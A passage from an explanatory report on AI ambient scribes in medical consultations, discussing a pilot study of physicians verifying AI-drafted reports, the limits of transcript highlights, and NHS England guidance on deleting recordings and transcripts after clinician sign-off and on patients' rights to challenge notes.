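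Physicians changed only about 8% of the drafts' content on average, raised one minor concern and found no safety-critical problems. Yet they rated the time saved at 4.79 on a ten-point scale, where 5 meant no change from writing the report themselves. Writing one typically took them at least 15 minutes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox". Because the physicians remained responsible for the report, they had to verify all of it, however accurate the draft was.

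The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The physicians rated the time they saved, and the pilot reports no timed comparison. One physician's average rating was 4.00 and another's was 5.38, so personal habits may have mattered as much as the software. No group worked without charts, so the charts could have saved time compared with a plain draft. The reports were not visit notes, and a doctor who has just seen the patient may need less time to check a draft.

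The pilot still points to a problem with transcript highlights. A highlight helps the doctor find the source of one line faster, but she is responsible for every line and for anything the draft leaves out. If a note had 40 statements and each check took ten seconds, checking them all would take nearly seven minutes. Checking only a few would be much quicker, but she would be relying on her own sense of which lines look suspicious.

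Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose that software direct physicians to the parts that most need attention, perhaps by showing how confident the model is. That would save time only if the warnings were reliable. If the software failed to flag N5, it could be worse than having no warning system, because the doctor might assume that an unflagged line was safe.

### When the recording and transcript are gone

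Highlights can help readers only while the transcript still exists. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* advises that an organisation could delete the recording and transcript and keep only the summary once a professional has signed it off as accurate and adequate. The organisation may keep them longer if it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy.

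Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that organisations "should typically" delete this material, which is firmer than the wording of the guidance. But NHS England also offers clinicians a script for explaining the scribe to patients, and the script says the recording will be deleted once the clinician has checked the notes. A clinician who reads it aloud has promised the patient this, even though the guidance leaves the organisation some choice.

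Early deletion protects the patient's privacy but makes the review before signing more important. NHS England tells clinicians to check the scribe's notes every time, soon enough for the review to be meaningful. If the doctor signs the invented draft without noticing that the dizziness is missing, her sign-off permits the deletion of the only record of T5.

The patient may later dispute the note. She has a right to copies of the recording and transcript if the organisation still holds them, and NHS England says that a request must pause any deletion of her data. If she makes the request after they have been deleted, she can get only the note, and she will not have T7 to support an objection that nobody examined her chest.

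The guidance, which NHS England last edited in June 2026, also allows a patient who challenges the accuracy of the data to ask the organisation to restrict its use until it has considered the challenge, and requires the organisation not to delete the data in the meantime. This protects the evidence only if the patient finds the error before the data is deleted, and she may not read the note until long after the visit.

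A hospital could use the exception for monitoring to check how well its highlights work. It might keep a sample of recordings, with the unedited drafts, highlights and signed notes, and delete the rest on schedule. Auditors could then measure how often the highlights led to the right passage and which errors clinicians missed. They would need the drafts to tell whether the scribe or the clinician introduced a mistake, and the recordings to detect transcription errors.

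Keeping a transcript longer can also preserve its mistakes. If a doctor names the wrong diagnosis during the visit, a later highlight on her words would seem to confirm it. NHS England requires organisations to record that the information is wrong, so that nobody relies on it or copies it into another summary, but does not expect them to rewrite the transcript.

A clinician could save a short quotation in the note before the transcript disappears, as Nabla's quotation feature allows. For the penicillin allergy, the patient's own words in T2 would give a later reader more evidence than N1 alone. But without the surrounding conversation, the reader could not tell whether the patient had corrected herself later in the call.
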